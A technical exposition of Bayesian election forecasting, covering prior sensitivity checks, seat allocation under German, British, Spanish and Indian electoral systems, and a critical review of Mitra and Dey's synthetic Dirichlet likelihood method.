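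One solution is to put a flat prior on the new party's share and use the last election only for how the rest of the vote divides among the older parties. In the example, this gives the new party 61/402, or 15.2%. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the polls, including any bias they share, and the analyst has no previous election from which to estimate that bias for this party.

Other information can partly replace past results. Stoetzer and colleagues set a new party's previous share to zero, but this is only one of several predictors, so good early polls can still raise the party's predicted share. For Podemos and Ciudadanos in Spain in 2015, Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon (2016, *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition*) built the prior from individual survey responses and kept it fairly flat for the national share.

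### Checking how much the prior matters

The most direct way to check how far the prior matters is to refit the model under other priors and compare the results, as in the table of four priors above. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) includes versions of a 2016 American forecast with and without the fundamentals. The version without them replaces the fundamentals prediction with zero on the logit scale, which means an even split in every state. This is still a prior, and a rather strange one for Utah or California, so a useful comparison needs alternatives that somebody might believe.

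Refitting a large model takes time, so analysts often reweight the draws they already have. Each draw θ receives the weight

w = new prior density at θ / old prior density at θ

and the weighted draws then represent the posterior under the new prior. The likelihood is the same in both posteriors and cancels.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a routine test. The test raises the prior to a power c close to 1, which reweights the posterior by p(θ)^(c−1), and measures how much the posterior changes. This divides a normal prior's standard deviation by √c. In the worked example with polls at 52% ± 2.5, doubling the prior's strength (c = 2) lowers the estimate from 50.9% to 50.2%, and halving it raises the estimate to 51.3%.

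The check then varies the strength of the likelihood in the same way. If the posterior changes with both the prior and the likelihood, the prior and the data may be in conflict. If it changes with the prior but hardly with the likelihood, the data are weak compared with the prior. The suggested warning level is 0.05 on a distance scale from 0 to 1. For a standard normal posterior, this corresponds to a shift in the mean of roughly 0.3 standard deviations when the strength doubles or halves.

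The test has two gaps that matter for elections. It changes the strength of a prior but doesn't move its centre independently, so it can't show what would happen if the fundamentals had predicted 54% instead of 48%. A flat prior raised to any power is still flat, so it always passes. Kallioinen and colleagues also warn against adjusting priors until the warnings stop. If an analyst deliberately based a prior on real knowledge, a conflict with the data may not be a good reason to change it.

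Reweighting fails when the new posterior is far from the old one, because a few draws then carry nearly all the weight. Han and colleagues deal with this by moving in small steps, a method they call sequential meta-posterior sampling. To widen the fundamentals prior by 25%, for instance, the program passes through 30 intermediate priors and updates the weights of 1,000 draws at each one. If the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted draws the weighted ones are worth) falls below 500, the program resamples the draws in proportion to their weights and moves each with a few steps of MCMC. In one example, the effective sample size fell to 873 after the first step, 609 after the second and 378 after the third, which triggered the resampling and MCMC.

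Han and colleagues tested this on *The Economist*'s model with data from the 2016 campaign, 90 days before the election. For each type of change, they compared the sequential method with running full MCMC at every step. The posterior means were nearly the same, and the sequential method took less total time with the same four-way parallel computing. They report that it needs a fraction of the computation of full reruns. It saves the most when reweighting alone is enough, and less when a large change requires a lot of new MCMC.

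Tightening the prior pulled the state forecasts towards the fundamentals, most clearly in Utah. In Arkansas, which had only one state poll at that point, a wider prior raised the Democratic forecast. In California and Ohio, which had many polls, changing the prior's width had less effect and mostly altered the projection for the remaining days. But when the team raised or lowered the fundamentals prediction itself for California, the state's forecast visibly moved in the same direction, despite the polls.

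## From vote shares to seats

If the exact vote shares are known, the electoral law determines the seats. An analyst who has draws of vote shares from the posterior therefore needs only one more step, which is to apply the law to every draw and record the seats. If f stands for the law and θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᴰ⁾ are the draws, then

f(θ⁽¹⁾), f(θ⁽²⁾), …, f(θ⁽ᴰ⁾)

are draws from the posterior of the seats.

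Applying the law once, to the average vote shares, saves work but gives a different answer from applying it to each draw and then averaging the seats. As Garcia Montalvo and colleagues point out, this is because seats are a non-linear function of votes. Suppose that a party is expected to win 51% of the two-party vote in each of ten districts, with a standard error of 4 points. The law gives the party all ten seats when applied to the averages, because this counts every narrow lead as a certain win. But the party's chance in each district is only 60%, so it wins six seats on average across the draws. The two methods would agree only under a law that gave every party seats in exact proportion to its votes.

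### A party on the threshold

German law comes close to that, except at the threshold. Parties with less than 5% of the vote get no seats unless they win at least three constituencies. The authorities divide each qualifying party's votes by a common divisor and round to the nearest whole number. If this gives too many seats, they raise the divisor and try again, as the Bundeswahlleiterin (the Federal Returning Officer) explains. Each qualifying party therefore receives almost exactly its share of the votes cast for qualifying parties.

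In the 2013 Forsa poll, the Union had 40% and the FDP 5%, together equal to the combined 45% of the SPD, the Greens and the Left. Smaller parties had the other 10%. The table shows how the seats are distributed if the FDP just reaches 5% and if it just misses it.

| | FDP at 5.0% | FDP just below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for parties with seats | 90% | 85% |
| Union's seat share | 44.4% | 47.1% |
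| FDP's seat share | 5.6% | 0% |
| Union and FDP together | 50.0% | 47.1% |
| SPD, Greens and Left together | 50.0% | 52.9% |

When the FDP misses the threshold, the seats it would have won go to the remaining parties in proportion to their votes. The Union gets less than half of them, so the coalition loses about 3 points.

When Bauer and colleagues applied the seat rules to their 10,000 draws for this poll, the coalition's seat share had two peaks because the FDP entered parliament in only about half of the draws. Based on the posterior's parameters, the peaks should lie near 50.2% with the FDP in parliament and near 47.0% without it. The first is slightly above 50.0% because the coalition's vote share is also higher, on average, in draws where the FDP clears the threshold.

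The coalition had a majority in 2,633 draws, or 26%. The FDP entered parliament in roughly half of the draws, and the coalition had a majority in slightly more than half of those. The Union almost never had a majority alone in this posterior.

The shortcut of applying the law once, to the posterior means, works badly here. The FDP's posterior mean is 5.02%, so the shortcut puts the party in parliament and gives the coalition 50.0% of the seats, while the average over the draws is about 48.6%. If Forsa had reported 4.9% for the FDP, the shortcut's estimate would have dropped to 47%, but the average over the draws would have fallen by less than half a point.

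The average over the draws is also a poor summary, because it lies in the dip between the two peaks. For the FDP alone, it is about 3% of the seats, a result that the law makes practically impossible. The party gets either no seats, as happened in the election, or at least about 5.5% of them.

A threshold can also change a coalition's chances of a majority when the coalition's support hardly changes. Between mid-June and mid-July 2013, the probability of a Union and FDP majority fell from nearly 70% to under 30% because the FDP had slipped to the 5% threshold, although the two parties' joint share of the qualifying vote changed only marginally. A coalition's seat share can depend on whether parties outside it pass the threshold. In late 2016, the distribution of the seat share for a possible coalition of the SPD, the Left and the Greens had two peaks, because in some draws the FDP missed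 the threshold and left more seats for the other parties.

### How much the peaks depend on the error model

The two peaks of 2013 depend on KOALA allowing only for sampling error and rounding. The sum of two equally high normal curves of the same width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Here the centres are about 3.2 points apart and each curve has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so there are two peaks. If the polls also shared a bias in the Union's share with a standard deviation of 2 points, each curve's standard deviation would rise to about 2.5 points and the peaks would merge into one. A bias of that size is modest, since German polls have missed the Union's share by 3.2 points on average. The distribution of the FDP's own seat share would still have two separate parts, one at zero and one above 5%.

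Shared bias also affects the probability of a majority. In 2017, with an effective sample size of around 3,000, Bauer and colleagues found that a Union and FDP coalition with 48% of the qualifying vote had less than a 1% chance of a majority. At 49% the chance was about 14%, and at 49.8% it was nearly 40%. Two days before the election, the coalition stood at 47.4% and had a 0.4% chance of a majority, which it did not win. Allowing for a shared bias of 2.5 points in the coalition's share would have raised that chance to about 17%.

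### Nine thousand votes in 2025

The German election of February 2025 produced the closest threshold result so far. The BSW, a new party founded by the left-wing politician Sahra Wagenknecht, won 4.981% of the vote, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025). The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zweite Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2025), a recommendation by the parliament's election review committee, reports that the party received 2,472,947 votes and needed another 9,529 to reach the threshold.

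The Union (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) won 208 of the 630 seats and the SPD won 120. They formed the government with 328 seats, 12 more than the 316 needed for a majority. If the BSW had entered the Bundestag, it would have had 35 seats, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Keine Neuauszählung der Bundestagswahl* (2026). The governing parties' proportional share of the other 595 would have been about 310, six short of a majority.

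Parties without seats received 13.7% of the vote, so a coalition needed half of the other 86.3%, or about 43.2%. With the BSW in parliament, it would have needed about 45.7%. The Union and the SPD had 45.0%, so they have a majority only because the BSW missed the threshold, as Rath (2026) also concludes in *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt*.

No poll could have settled in advance whether the BSW would enter parliament. The party missed the 5% threshold by 0.019 percentage points, while the standard error for a party at 5% in a poll of 2,000 people is about 0.5 points. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gap would take a random sample of about 1.3 million people. Even a poll that matched the BSW's final share exactly would have implied a probability of entry of just under 50%. A sound seat forecast would have included both a parliament with a majority for the Union and the SPD and one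 without.

The official count was itself uncertain on this scale. Corrections between the provisional and final results gave the BSW 4,277 more votes, almost half the number it still lacked afterwards. The party demanded a full recount, arguing among other things that election workers had confused it with another party, Bündnis Deutschland. It extrapolated that up to about 33,000 of its votes could have been miscounted.

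The Bundestag rejected the demand in December 2025, and the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the party's complaint in a decision dated 20 October 2026 and published in November, so there will be no recount. The newspaper Bayerische Staatszeitung quotes the court as finding that the complaint did not describe an error affecting seats concretely enough. The court ruled the complaint inadmissible, but according to Sauer (2026, *Zwischen Substantiierung und Delegitimierung*), it still examined the party's arguments carefully and rebutted them.

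A simulation also needs to include the legal exceptions to the 5% threshold. In this election, the SSW, which is exempt because it represents a national minority, won a seat with 0.2% of the vote. A program that applied the threshold to every party would give that seat to another party in every draw.

### Plurality systems and uniform swing

In single-member plurality districts, national vote shares alone do not determine the seats. The analyst also needs each party's share in every district, where there may be no polls at all. The oldest solution is uniform swing, which assumes that a party's share changes by the same number of points everywhere. If the party had a share uᵢ in district i and U nationally at the last election, and has V nationally in a draw, its new share in the district is

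vᵢ = uᵢ + (V − U)

If one of two competing parties rises from 47% to 50% of the national vote, then under uniform swing it gains every district where it previously had between 47% and 50%. There are usually many such districts.

The cube rule describes the typical size of this effect. It is a historical approximation for two-party contests under plurality voting, and it sets the ratio of the parties' seats equal to the cube of the ratio of their votes:

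s / (1 − s) = (v / (1 − v))³

For v = 52%, the ratio of votes is 52/48 = 1.083 and its cube is 1.271, which gives a seat share of 1.271/2.271, or 56%. A party 2 points above half the vote is therefore 6 points above half the seats. Near an even split, each point of error in the vote share becomes about 3 points of error in the seat share. In a parliament of 650 seats, a 2.5-point bias shared by the polls would shift the seat estimate by nearly 50 seats.

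The factor of three depends on how much the party's vote share varies between districts. If its district shares follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of σ points, the seat share changes by about 40/σ points for each point of vote, so a σ of 13.3 points gives a factor of three. In a country with more one-sided districts, σ might be 20 points. The factor would then be two, and 52% of the vote would win only 54% of the seats.

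The British election of 2024 provides a rough check on the cube rule. Labour won 33.7% of the vote and the Conservatives 23.7%, so Labour had 58.7% of the votes for these two parties. From that share, the cube rule predicts that Labour would win 74% of the two parties' seats, and it won 77% (411 against 121). That is close for such a simple formula, though the rule does not cover the 118 seats that went to others.

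Uniform swing can give impossible vote shares when changes are large. A party that loses 20 points nationally can't lose 20 points in a district where it had only 15. Swings also differ between districts, for example when a party loses mostly one type of voter. A new party has no previous shares to apply a swing to.

### Why district errors must be correlated

To allow for differences between districts, the analyst can add a local error rᵢ:

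vᵢ = uᵢ + (V − U) + rᵢ

Each draw then contains one national share V, which moves every district together, and a separate rᵢ for each district. Putting all the uncertainty into rᵢ and drawing the districts independently would be a serious mistake.

In this example, a party's expected shares across 100 districts follow a normal curve with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 13.3 points, as in the cube rule. The analyst believes the forecast for a single district has an error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table compares two ways of simulating that error and adds a third case with the national error alone.

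| | National error | Local error | 95% range of seats | Probability of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent districts | 0 | 4.0 | 51 to 61 | 98% |
| Correlated districts | 2.5 | 3.1 | 41 to 70 | 76% |
| National error only | 2.5 | 0 | 41 to 70 | 77% |

In the first two rows, every district has the same total error and the same chance of being won. Only the correlation between districts differs, from zero in the first row to 0.39 in the second. The second range is almost three times as wide because independent errors largely cancel across districts, as they do across polls. The first row in effect assumes that the analyst knows the national vote with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

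The third row is almost the same as the second because local errors barely affect the total number of seats once the model includes the national error. They still strongly affect the chances in a particular district and the forecasts for parties whose prospects depend on a few places.

Districts in the same region or of the same type also move together. If polls include too few voters without a degree, the error will be largest where such voters are common. This is why the American models described earlier give similar states more strongly correlated errors.

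### Seats by province in Spain

Spain uses proportional representation, but each of its 52 provinces fills its own share of the 350 seats. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues explain the formula Spain uses, the D'Hondt method, as a market in which parties buy seats with votes. Every seat in a province takes the same number of votes, and each party gets as many whole seats as its votes cover. The number of votes per seat rises until the parties' seats add up to the number available. Leftover votes are wasted, as are votes for parties with less than 3% in the province.

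The number of seats in a province greatly affects how vote shares translate into seats. In this invented example, each of four parties has the same vote share in a province with 5 seats as in one with 35. The remaining 5% of the vote goes to parties below the 3% threshold.

| | Votes | Seats out of 5 | Seats out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 34% | 2 (40%) | 13 (37%) |
| Party B | 28% | 2 (40%) | 10 (29%) |
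| Party C | 20% | 1 (20%) | 7 (20%) |
| Party D | 13% | 0 (0%) | 5 (14%) |

In the small province, a party needs about 13.5% of the vote for each seat, and party D falls just short of winning one. In the large province, it needs only about 2.6%, and the result is nearly proportional. The average Spanish province has fewer than seven seats, so a party with moderate support everywhere can waste many votes, while a party with the same number of votes concentrated in a few provinces can do much better.

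Most Spanish polls report only national figures. One team forecasting the 2015 election therefore used a government survey of 17,452 people to estimate how each party's support differed between provinces. The team simulated results for all 52 provinces, converted each simulation into seats, and weighted it by the probability of the published national polls if that simulation were the true result. The forecast was the weighted average of the simulations. The national polls determined most of the overall level of support (the survey model had a weight of about 35%), and the survey determined how that support was distributed across provinces.

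The forecast gave the two traditional parties, the conservative PP and the socialist PSOE, a larger share of seats than of votes. The PP, for example, was forecast to win 27.5% of the vote and about 36% of the seats. The team attributes this to the rural bias of the Spanish allocation, which gives thinly populated provinces more seats per voter. The two new parties, Podemos and Ciudadanos, had symmetric vote forecasts, but their seat forecasts had a long upper tail because the D'Hondt method gives a party more seats per vote as it grows. Calculating seats from average votes alone would have missed that tail.

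The team also tested the model on the 2016 election. For comparison, they used a regression that predicts a party's seats from its previous seats, economic growth and the average of the polls.

| | Forecast seats | Actual seats | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP, 2015 | 125 | 123 | 106 |
| PSOE, 2015 | 75 | 90 | 138 |
| PP, 2016 | 119 | 137 | 165 |
| PSOE, 2016 | 80 | 85 | 113 |

The model's average error was 10 seats, against 30 for the regression. That is a clear improvement, but the regression was a weak benchmark. The corresponding regression for vote shares predicted 61% for the PSOE in 2015, when the party won 22%. The smaller error is therefore little evidence of how the model would compare with a better method.

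In 2015 the model underestimated the PSOE by 1.7 points in votes and by 14.5 seats, or 4 points of seat share. It underestimated the PP's vote by 1.2 points but overestimated its seats by 2, so the PP's seat forecast was accurate partly because errors offset each other. Ciudadanos won 40 seats, in the lower tail of its forecast distribution. The comparison with the regression leaves out both new parties, although the team designed the model for elections with new parties.

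### Estimating every district from one survey

The Spanish team uses multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) for the provinces. MRP estimates results in every district from one large survey, even where the survey reached only a few people.

The first step is a regression that predicts a respondent's vote from personal characteristics and place of residence. The Spanish version used sex, age, education, employment, size of municipality and province. These define 8,424 types of voter, with an average of about two respondents each, which is too few to estimate each type separately. The regression therefore adds up an effect for each characteristic. The prediction for a 30-year-old graduate in Albacete draws on all the young people, graduates and Albacete residents in the survey.

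"Multilevel" means that the effects of the provinces come from a common distribution, whose width the model estimates. This pulls a province with few respondents towards the value that the model would predict for similar places. For example, 50 respondents in a district give a standard error of about 7 points. If similar districts typically differ by 5 points, the weight of the district's own respondents is

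5² / (5² + 7²) ≈ 1/3

and the other two thirds come from what the model has learned elsewhere.

The second step, poststratification, uses census data on how many people of each type live in each district. If μₙ is the probability that a person of type n votes for the party, and wᵢₙ is the fraction of people in district i who belong to that type, the party's estimated share is

vᵢ = Σₙ μₙ wᵢₙ

Suppose 50% of graduates and 30% of other voters support the party. Its estimated share is 40% in a district where half the voters are graduates and 34% where a fifth are. The full model repeats this calculation for every draw of the regression's parameters. This automatically correlates the district results, because a draw with low support among graduates lowers the party's share in every district with many graduates.

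MRP can correct for an unrepresentative sample, such as one with too many graduates, but only on characteristics included in the model. If the graduates who answer surveys vote differently from those who don't, the error passes into every district. MRP can also misestimate the differences between districts. In the Spanish survey it overestimated them, and the team found that the size of the overestimate varied between surveys, so they couldn't rely on a fixed correction.

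British pollsters used MRP widely in the 2024 general election. The table compares the final MRP estimates from YouGov, More in Common and Survation with the result.

| | Labour | Conservatives | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 431 | 102 | 72 |
| More in Common | 430 | 126 | 52 |
| Survation | 484 | 64 | 61 |
| Result | 411 | 121 | 72 |

YouGov, More in Common and Survation all correctly predicted a very large Labour majority. YouGov and More in Common were within about 20 seats for each of the three parties, which is good for an election in which the Conservatives lost about 20 points of the vote. Survation gave Labour 73 seats too many and the Conservatives little more than half their actual number. The method alone doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because the companies' different samples and regressions changed Labour's predicted total by more than 50 seats.

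All three also overestimated Labour. National polls at the end of the campaign put the party at about 39% in Great Britain, and it won just under 35%. An error of 4 points could easily have put a seat estimate off by far more than 20 seats, so the two better estimates probably benefited from errors that cancelled out, as the Spanish forecast for the PP did.

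## When the likelihood has to be simulated

Some surveys provide evidence about seats as well as votes. In India the public and the media care mainly about the seat forecast, and a survey conducted in a sample of districts can report which party leads in each. The methods above use only vote shares as data and calculate the seats afterwards. *Evaluating District-based Election Surveys with Synthetic Dirichlet Likelihood* (Mitra and Dey, 2023) builds a likelihood for both votes and seats in single-member plurality elections with three main parties. The unknown result X consists of the parties' vote and seat shares, and a survey result Y consists of estimates of those shares.

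### Why there is no formula

The probability of a survey result depends on how each party's voters are spread over the districts, which the national totals don't determine. Mitra and Dey give an example with 25 voters in five districts of five, where party A has 15 supporters and party B has 10.

| A's supporters in each district | Seats for A | Seats for B |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 0 |
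| 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 |

There are 651 ways to divide A's supporters among the five districts. A wins five seats in one of them, four in 150, three in 450 and two in 50. If A has 15 votes and two seats, the likelihood of a survey is its average probability over those 50 arrangements, weighted by how plausible each one is. In general, with Z for the complete result in every district,

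P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | Z) × P(Z | X)

where the sum runs over every possible Z. A computer can easily add up 50 terms, but Himachal Pradesh has 4.2 million voters in 68 districts. Mitra and Dey also have no formula for P(Z | X), because their election models are programs that place voters one after another.

Statisticians call such a likelihood intractable, and they have two classical methods for handling it. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) simulates data under many possible values of the unknown and keeps the values whose simulated data are close to the real data. Population geneticists developed it, according to *Bootstrapped synthetic likelihood* (2017). The other method, synthetic likelihood, fits a standard distribution to the simulated data and uses that distribution's density at the real data as the likelihood. This distribution is usually normal, as in the original 2010 version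 described in *Approximating the Likelihood in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2018). Mitra and Dey use both methods, but replace the normal distribution with a Dirichlet because their data are shares.

### Spreading voters over districts

Each simulation starts with national vote shares and a Dirichlet prior on them. An election model then assigns voters to districts. Mitra and Dey take two such models from earlier work.

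The first model concentrates support by district. A new voter in district s chooses party k with probability

γ × (k's share among earlier voters in s) + (1 − γ) × (k's national share)

Suppose a party has 40% nationally but 60% among the first voters in a district. With γ = 0.9, the next voter supports it with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. Early leads therefore tend to persist, and districts diverge. If γ is low, every district resembles the nation and the largest party wins almost every seat.

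In *Agent-based Simulation of District-based Elections*, Mitra (2022) ran this model for parties with 40%, 30% and 30% of the vote across 100 districts. The parties won an average of 66, 17 and 17 seats with γ = 0.8, and 48, 26 and 26 with γ = 0.9.

The second model gives each party k its own concentration parameter γₖ. With probability γₖ, the model places a supporter of k in a district chosen in proportion to the party's existing support there. Otherwise, it places the supporter in a district chosen at random. This model can produce upsets in which a party wins the most votes but not the most seats. In one of Mitra's examples, the parties have 40%, 35% and 25% of the vote. If only the largest party's supporters cluster strongly, it wins 45 seats and the second party wins 55. If only the second party's supporters cluster, the largest party wins 67 and the second wins 33.

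The choice of γ can affect the forecast more than the survey results do. In the 2015 Delhi election, the winning party took 67 of 70 seats. Mitra's first model gave it 68 with γ = 0.86 and 37 with γ = 0.99. The best-fitting values for three Delhi elections were between 0.86 and 0.89, so a forecaster could reasonably have reused the value from an earlier election. The second model's parameters were less stable. The value for the second-placed party ranged from 0.55 to 0.89, although this was not necessarily the same party each time.

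### Simulated surveys and the fitted Dirichlet

In the survey model, a pollster picks some of the districts at random and interviews the same number of randomly chosen people in each, and everyone answers truthfully. A party's vote share in the survey is its share of all respondents, and its seat share is the fraction of visited districts in which it leads among that district's respondents.

This random choice of districts and voters follows *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (2022), which studies how many votes a survey must sample to predict the winner. For a broad class of methods, the minimum grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε measures how close the contest is. Halving ε therefore requires 16 times as many sampled votes, compared with four times as many in a single district.

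To evaluate a candidate result, Mitra and Dey simulate 200 complete elections and draw 100 surveys from each. For each election, they fit one Dirichlet distribution to the 100 vote estimates and another to the 100 seat estimates. The likelihood of the actual survey is the product of the two densities, averaged over the elections. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior density gives the posterior density, up to a constant. Evaluating one candidate result takes about five minutes on an ordinary desktop processor for a state with 10 million voters and 100 districts, so evaluating 100 takes more than eight hours.

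Multiplying the two densities assumes that a survey's vote and seat estimates are independent once Z is fixed. They aren't, because both come from the same districts, although Mitra and Dey write that the survey model ensures independence. For example, suppose the arrangement is 5, 5, 2, 2, 1 and a survey covers everyone in two districts. If those are A's two strongholds, the estimates for A are 100% of the vote and both seats. If they are the two districts where A has two supporters, the estimates are 40% and no seats. Multiplying the densities treats the effect of a single choice of districts as two separate pieces of evidence.

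Small parties cause another problem, because a survey can miss every seat they won. The third party in Himachal Pradesh won about 3 of the 68 seats, so a survey of 17 districts would miss all three about 42% of the time and report a seat share of zero. At a share of exactly zero, a Dirichlet density is usually either zero or infinite. The program has to replace the zero with a small number, and the density then depends on the number chosen. *Bootstrapped synthetic likelihood* warns that the normal version works well only when the simulated data are roughly normal. The same caution applies to the Dirichlet version, because the Dirichlet distribution is smooth and a handful of districts can produce only a few different seat shares.

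### Keeping the simulations that resemble the surveys

Comparing candidates doesn't directly give a distribution for a single party's votes or seats. For that, Mitra and Dey propose a form of ABC:

1. Draw vote shares from the prior.
2. Spread the voters over the districts with an election model and count the seats.
3. Simulate a survey of this election.
4. Keep the vote and seat shares if the simulated survey is close to the observed surveys, and otherwise discard them.
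5. Repeat until there are enough accepted results.

They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical sets of shares and grows as they differ, and also suggest checking that the parties finish in the same order. The analyst has to set a limit on the divergence. A strict limit rejects nearly every simulation, while a loose one accepts elections that fit the surveys badly and makes the posterior too wide. Synthetic likelihood needs no such limit, but it relies on the assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Bayesian inference using synthetic likelihood* (2019) finds that it needs less computation than standard ABC.

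Mitra and Dey then fit Dirichlet distributions to the accepted results, which gives a Beta curve for each party's votes and another for its seats. In all four states they studied, the peaks of these curves put the parties in the right order. They describe the peaks as quite accurate for votes but not for seats. A Beta curve also normally has only one peak, so it would hide a posterior in which a party wins either very few or very many seats.

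### Four Indian states

Mitra and Dey tested the method on recent state elections, using five simulated surveys for each. The table gives percentages for the parties that placed first, second and third by votes.

| | Districts | Actual votes | Actual seats | Seats, median survey | Best candidate, seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himachal Pradesh | 68 | 45 / 43 / 12 | 59 / 37 / 4 | 53 / 40 / 7 | 54 / 44 / 2 |
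| Gujarat | 182 | 56 / 30 / 14 | 88 / 9 / 3 | 87 / 9 / 3 | the actual result |
| Karnataka | 224 | 46 / 39 / 15 | 62 / 30 / 8 | 62 / 28 / 10 | the actual result |
| Tripura | 60 | 42 / 38 / 20 | 55 / 23 / 22 | not given | no clear winner |

Mitra and Dey put the true result on the list of candidates, which makes it less impressive that their method recovered the exact result in two states. With three parties, 182 seats can be divided in 16,836 ways, so a forecaster's list of about 100 candidates would almost certainly not include the right one. The tests show that the method can often pick the true result, or one close to it, when the true result is on the list.

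The surveys were also ideal, because Mitra and Dey simulated them from the official results instead of using published polls. The simulation used the same survey model that the likelihood assumes, so the surveys had sampling error but no bias. The first party in Himachal Pradesh led by only 2 points, so a shared bias of 2 points against it and in favour of the second party would have put the second party ahead in the average survey, and more surveys would not have corrected this.

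Actual Indian polls also differ from Mitra and Dey's simulated ones. Karandikar (2018), in *Power and Limitations of Opinion Polls*, describes surveys that visit about 20% of constituencies and choose 400 voters in each. Mitra and Dey's simulated surveys of Himachal Pradesh, with 1% of all voters in a quarter of the districts, have almost 2,500 respondents per district. Karandikar also forecasts a party's seats by adding up its chances of winning each constituency, rather than counting the constituencies in which it leads. To calculate these chances, he estimates the swing since the last election and applies it to every constituency. If a party is estimated at 51% against 49% with a standard error of 8 points, for example, he gives it a 55% chance. Mitra and Dey's likelihood would be wrong for such a forecast, even if the interviews were unbiased.

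The figures for Himachal Pradesh are also inconsistent. In the text, the best candidate gives the first party 60% of the seats and the second 40%, but the table in the same paper lists 54%, 44% and 2%, a difference of about four seats for the first party. The conference version, *Evaluating District-based Election Surveys with Synthetic Dirichlet Likelihood* (Mitra and Dey, 2024), contains both sets of figures. The first party has a majority in both sets, and it actually won 59% of the seats.

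### Tripura

The method failed in Tripura, where the third party won 20% of the vote and 13 of the 60 seats. Mitra and Dey explain that the party's support was extremely uneven across districts. The first election model could not reproduce the result with any value of γ, so Mitra and Dey used the second. The table shows four of the second model's ten best candidates, based on five surveys.

| Rank | Votes (%) | Seats | Log density |
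|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 / 36 / 22 | 55 / 4 / 1 | 25.44 |
| 2 | 41 / 39 / 20 | 26 / 29 / 5 | 25.34 |
| 3 | 38 / 36 / 25 | 33 / 24 / 3 | 24.86 |
| 10 | 43 / 32 / 25 | 35 / 13 / 12 | 18.47 |
| Actual result | 42 / 38 / 20 | 33 / 14 / 13 | not in the top ten |

The best candidate result gives the first party 55 seats, 22 more than it won. The next best gives the second party the lead, and its density is only about 10% lower. If the ten best candidates were the only possible results, with probabilities proportional to their densities, the second party, which won 14 seats, would have a 35% chance of winning the most seats. The tenth candidate is closest to the actual seats, but its density is about a thousandth of the first's.

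Mitra and Dey describe this as a posterior with several modes, in which very different results seem equally likely. That description fits the numbers, but the cause is probably the election model rather than a lack of evidence. A survey of 15 districts would on average have found the third party ahead in about three of them, which suggests roughly 13 seats, but the best candidate result gives it one. Counting who led in the surveyed districts would have predicted the third party's seats better than the posterior did. More surveys can't fix this if the election model hardly ever produces results like the true one.

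### Five priors and one survey

Mitra and Dey used a single simulated survey of Himachal Pradesh to test the effect of the prior. In that survey, the parties had 48%, 42% and 10% of the vote, and 76%, 16% and 8% of the seats. These seat shares fit 25 visited districts, although a quarter of the state's districts would be 17. Each prior had the weight of 20 imaginary respondents, and each test compared 100 candidate results, including the true one.

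The first four columns of the table come from the paper. The fifth is the Dirichlet formula evaluated at the actual vote shares, and the last is the difference between the two log densities.

| Prior | Best candidate, votes | Best candidate, seats | Log posterior density at actual result | Log prior density there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 12, 2) | 46 / 43 / 11 | 59 / 40 / 1 | 6.41 | 1.65 | 4.76 |
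| (8, 10, 2) | 49 / 41 / 10 | 72 / 28 / 0 | 7.29 | 2.71 | 4.58 |
| (9, 9, 2) | 48 / 42 / 10 | 63 / 37 / 0 | 7.50 | 2.87 | 4.63 |
| (10, 8, 2) | 51 / 40 / 9 | 65 / 31 / 4 | 7.48 | 2.80 | 4.68 |
| (12, 6, 2) | 49 / 42 / 9 | 78 / 22 / 0 | 6.50 | 1.93 | 4.57 |

Mitra and Dey note that the density at the actual result is highest when the two leading parties have equal prior parameters, which is a property of the prior and not of the survey. The last column is the log likelihood, which should be the same in every row because the survey is the same. It varies by up to 0.2, a rough measure of the noise from using a limited number of simulations. The two best candidates in Tripura differ by only 0.1, so another run could easily have reversed their order.

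The priors can't explain most of the variation in the first party's most likely seat share, which ranges from 59% to 78%. From the first row to the last, the priors increasingly favour candidates with a high ratio of first-party to second-party votes. If all five tests had used the same candidates and exact likelihoods, the most likely candidate's ratio could never fall from one row to the next. It falls twice, going from 1.07 to 1.20, 1.14, 1.28 and 1.17. Either the tests used different lists of candidates, or simulation noise changed the candidates' order.

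The prior's own effect is easy to calculate for any two candidates. Replacing the first prior in the table with the last multiplies the density of the candidate with 78% of the seats, relative to the one with 59%, by only 1.7. This is because the prior applies directly only to vote shares, which differ by at most 3 points between the two candidates. The candidates with 72% and 78% of the seats have almost the same vote shares, so the prior hardly distinguishes between them.

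A better test would use one fixed list of candidate results for all five priors. A new prior only reweights the existing likelihoods, so they wouldn't have to be simulated again, and the test would take seconds instead of hours. It would still be limited to the results on the list. The "mode" in these experiments is the best of about 100 candidate results, which can be some distance from the mode of the full posterior.

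Mitra and Dey found that with five surveys instead of one, candidates closer to the true result generally had higher densities under all five priors. Bayes' rule leads us to expect this when the surveys are unbiased and the election model is adequate.

### More surveys, more districts or more people

Mitra and Dey also varied the number of surveys in Himachal Pradesh, using 2, 5, 10 and 20. As the number rose, candidate results far from the true result lost density. In the actual election, the first party won 59% of the seats and the second party won 37%. The second party nevertheless won the most seats in seven of the ten best candidate results with two surveys, and in three of the ten best with 20.

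Twenty surveys of this size amount to 840,000 interviews, a fifth of the number of voters, so it is surprising that so many wrong results remain near the top. A likely reason is that the list of candidate results was short. If they came from the (8, 10, 2) prior, only two or three in 100 would be within 2 points of the true vote shares of both leading parties. The ten best would then have to include results far from the true one, however narrow the posterior was. The table for this experiment omits the densities, which would show how far behind these results were.

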